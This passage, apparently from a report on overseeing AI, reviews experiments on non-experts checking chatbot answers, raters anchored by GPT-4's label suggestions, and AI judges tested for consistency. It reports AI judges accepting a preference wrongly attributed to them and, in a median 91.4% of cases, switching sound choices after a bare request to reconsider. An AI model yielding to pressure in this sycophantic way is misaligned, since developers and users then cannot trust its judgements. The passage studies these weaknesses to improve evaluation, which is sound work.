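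| Task | People alone | AI alone, best method | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Long stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |

The results come from only four people per task. The team excluded the best performer from each group of five because the experiment was about people who lack the necessary knowledge, and those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors wouldn't.

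The chatbot's help also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the researchers combined four people's assisted answers in a vote weighted by confidence, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants seem to have answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the chatbot. Those who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with it (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong), and those who didn't consult it at all did best.

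A rough calculation shows that the assisted participants could have reached their score without catching any of the chatbot's mistakes. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores about 57%, the same as Bowman's participants working alone. With simple prompting, the chatbot also scored 57%. If the person relies on it for everything they don't know, the pair scores 43% + (57% × 0.57), or about 75%, which is what the assisted participants scored.

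Prior knowledge can't explain the gain on the stories, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Some participants checked the chatbot's answers by asking for quotations and looking them up in the text. Assistance may therefore work better when the AI can point to evidence that a person can verify quickly.

### Arguments for both sides

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four questions right.

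People were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards, but they would have done even better by accepting its first answer every time. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both options. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned tests found no significant improvement.

The arguments did make people more sceptical. Those who read them moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. That result came from an exploratory analysis. Their stated probabilities were also further from the truth overall (a mean squared error of 0.376, compared with 0.329). A rater who doubts everything will catch more errors but also reject more good answers. Whether the extra scepticism is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an accepted error does.

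### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, in the same four fields except that surgery replaced medicine. For each question, people first gave the probability that each option was right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. They revised them again after about 20 minutes of online research without chatbots, which came to about 16 hours of research per person over all 48 questions.

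Half of the participants also got six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Those who got them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so people who copied its answers would have matched or slightly beaten both groups.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant concluded that the AI must be right because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

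That makes some sense. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up contrary evidence for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If a search finds no contrary evidence, the chance that the AI is right rises to 80%, but if it finds some, the chance falls to 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, the confidence of a person who weighed the evidence properly would fall from 75% to about 66%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe.

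Other causes may have contributed. Some people who couldn't make sense of what they found relied on the AI's good record instead, which would also have increased their confidence. Everyone also saw the AI's answer before doing research, so the experiment can't show how they would have done if they had researched first.

On average, the research roughly doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer. But anyone who became surer of every AI answer would also have improved by this measure, because three-quarters of the answers were right.

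The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the truth. The guided group did slightly but significantly worse than the other group in the first wave of participants, but there was no difference in the second.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to these simple methods. They didn't test longer debates between AI systems, they gave specialist questions to non-experts, and they used models from 2023. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but people would be more tempted to rely on it, and the remaining mistakes could be harder to find.

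### Labels that an AI suggests

Having an AI propose each label and a person approve it might save developers time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 raters and more than 7,000 labelled excerpts. The main task was to mark themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York, using a list of 20 labels. Five people read each excerpt. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text or already highlighted on the screen.

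The suggestions didn't save time. Raters averaged 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, though the assisted groups also had to say how helpful each set of suggestions was. The assisted raters felt more confident about their work.

The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% among unaided raters and by 81% to 87% among raters who saw the suggestions. Unaided raters marked "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in four excerpts, while those who saw the suggestions as text marked it in 19. A researcher using the assisted labels could reach a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

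Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's original labels against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Its labels were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from raters adopting its suggestions. Llama 3.1, tested in the same way, went from 0.44 to 0.79.

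The usual quality controls would have missed the problem. Raters failed 11.6% of the check items, and the suggestions did not significantly change that rate. The check items were clear cases that nearly everyone had agreed on, so a rater could pass them and still accept doubtful suggestions elsewhere. Agreement between raters also rose, because they had all seen the same suggestions. With highlighted labels, unanimous support for GPT-4's choices rose from 8% to 38%.

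The themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed something that unaided people missed, and the experiment doesn't show which labels were better. But it shows that five people's approval is weak evidence for a label if they all saw the AI's choice first. To measure how good a model is, a developer needs labels from people who haven't seen its answers.

### AI judges in place of people

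AI judges don't get tired, and they cost far less than people. But an AI judge, like a human rater, can be perfectly consistent and still biased. Adding more judges may not help much, since the nine in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

Wu tested whether 15 models would stand by their own choices. Each model chose between the answers in 200 pairs from the Anthropic data and gave reasons. Wu then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to explain why. Nine models almost always corrected this mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

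Some models may have noticed the swap only because they reread their earlier reasons. When Wu had them give only a letter in the first round, four of the 15 accepted the swap significantly more often. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models noticed nearly every swap with or without earlier reasons to reread, probably because they went back to the answers.

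Most of the models changed their choices under mild pressure. When Wu correctly named the model's choice but added, "I think you should reconsider", the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two.

Many preference comparisons are close, so changing a judgement isn't always unreasonable. Most AI judges also work in a single pass with nobody arguing, so Wu's test is more relevant to judges that take part in a conversation or read another model's opinion than to ordinary scoring. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or old by late 2026. Wu also cites research on other weaknesses, in which AI evaluators favoured options they had already chosen, and in which models were too confident at first but too easily swayed by criticism.

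AI judges also inherit preferences from people. For example, the reward model Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored padding and jargon more than people did. Replacing raters with such a judge removes day-to-day variation but can strengthen a shared error and apply it to every item.

### Why agreement with people can't show that a judge is better

Developers often test an AI judge by how well it agrees with human labels. This is a reasonable way to find a cheap substitute for the raters, but it can't show that a judge is better than they are.

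Suppose raters are right on 75% of two-way comparisons. A perfect judge would agree with them 75% of the time. A judge that copied their labels but flipped a random 10% would agree with them 90% of the time but be right on only 70% of comparisons, so a developer who chose the judge that agreed with raters more often would pick the less accurate one.

These raters are right on 75% of comparisons, so a judge that agrees with them on 80% could have an accuracy anywhere from 55% to 95%. It would be 55% if the raters were right on every comparison where the two differ, and 95% if the judge were. The developer can find out where the judge falls in that range by carefully checking only those comparisons. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong, so those comparisons can't make one more accurate than the other.

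For 1,000 comparisons, this means 200 careful checks. If the judge is right on 130 of them and the raters on 70, the judge is six percentage points more accurate overall. The checkers shouldn't know which answer the AI preferred, because participants in these experiments readily deferred to it.

These checks show whether the judge or the raters are more accurate, but not how accurate either is, because they leave out any mistakes that both make on the other 800 comparisons. Finding those mistakes requires answers that don't depend on the judge or the raters. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such answers for a collection of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, maths, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in many of the flawed ones. A judge has to say whether a solution is flawed and, where the notes allow it, identify the error.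 The second step catches judges that reject a bad solution for the wrong reason.
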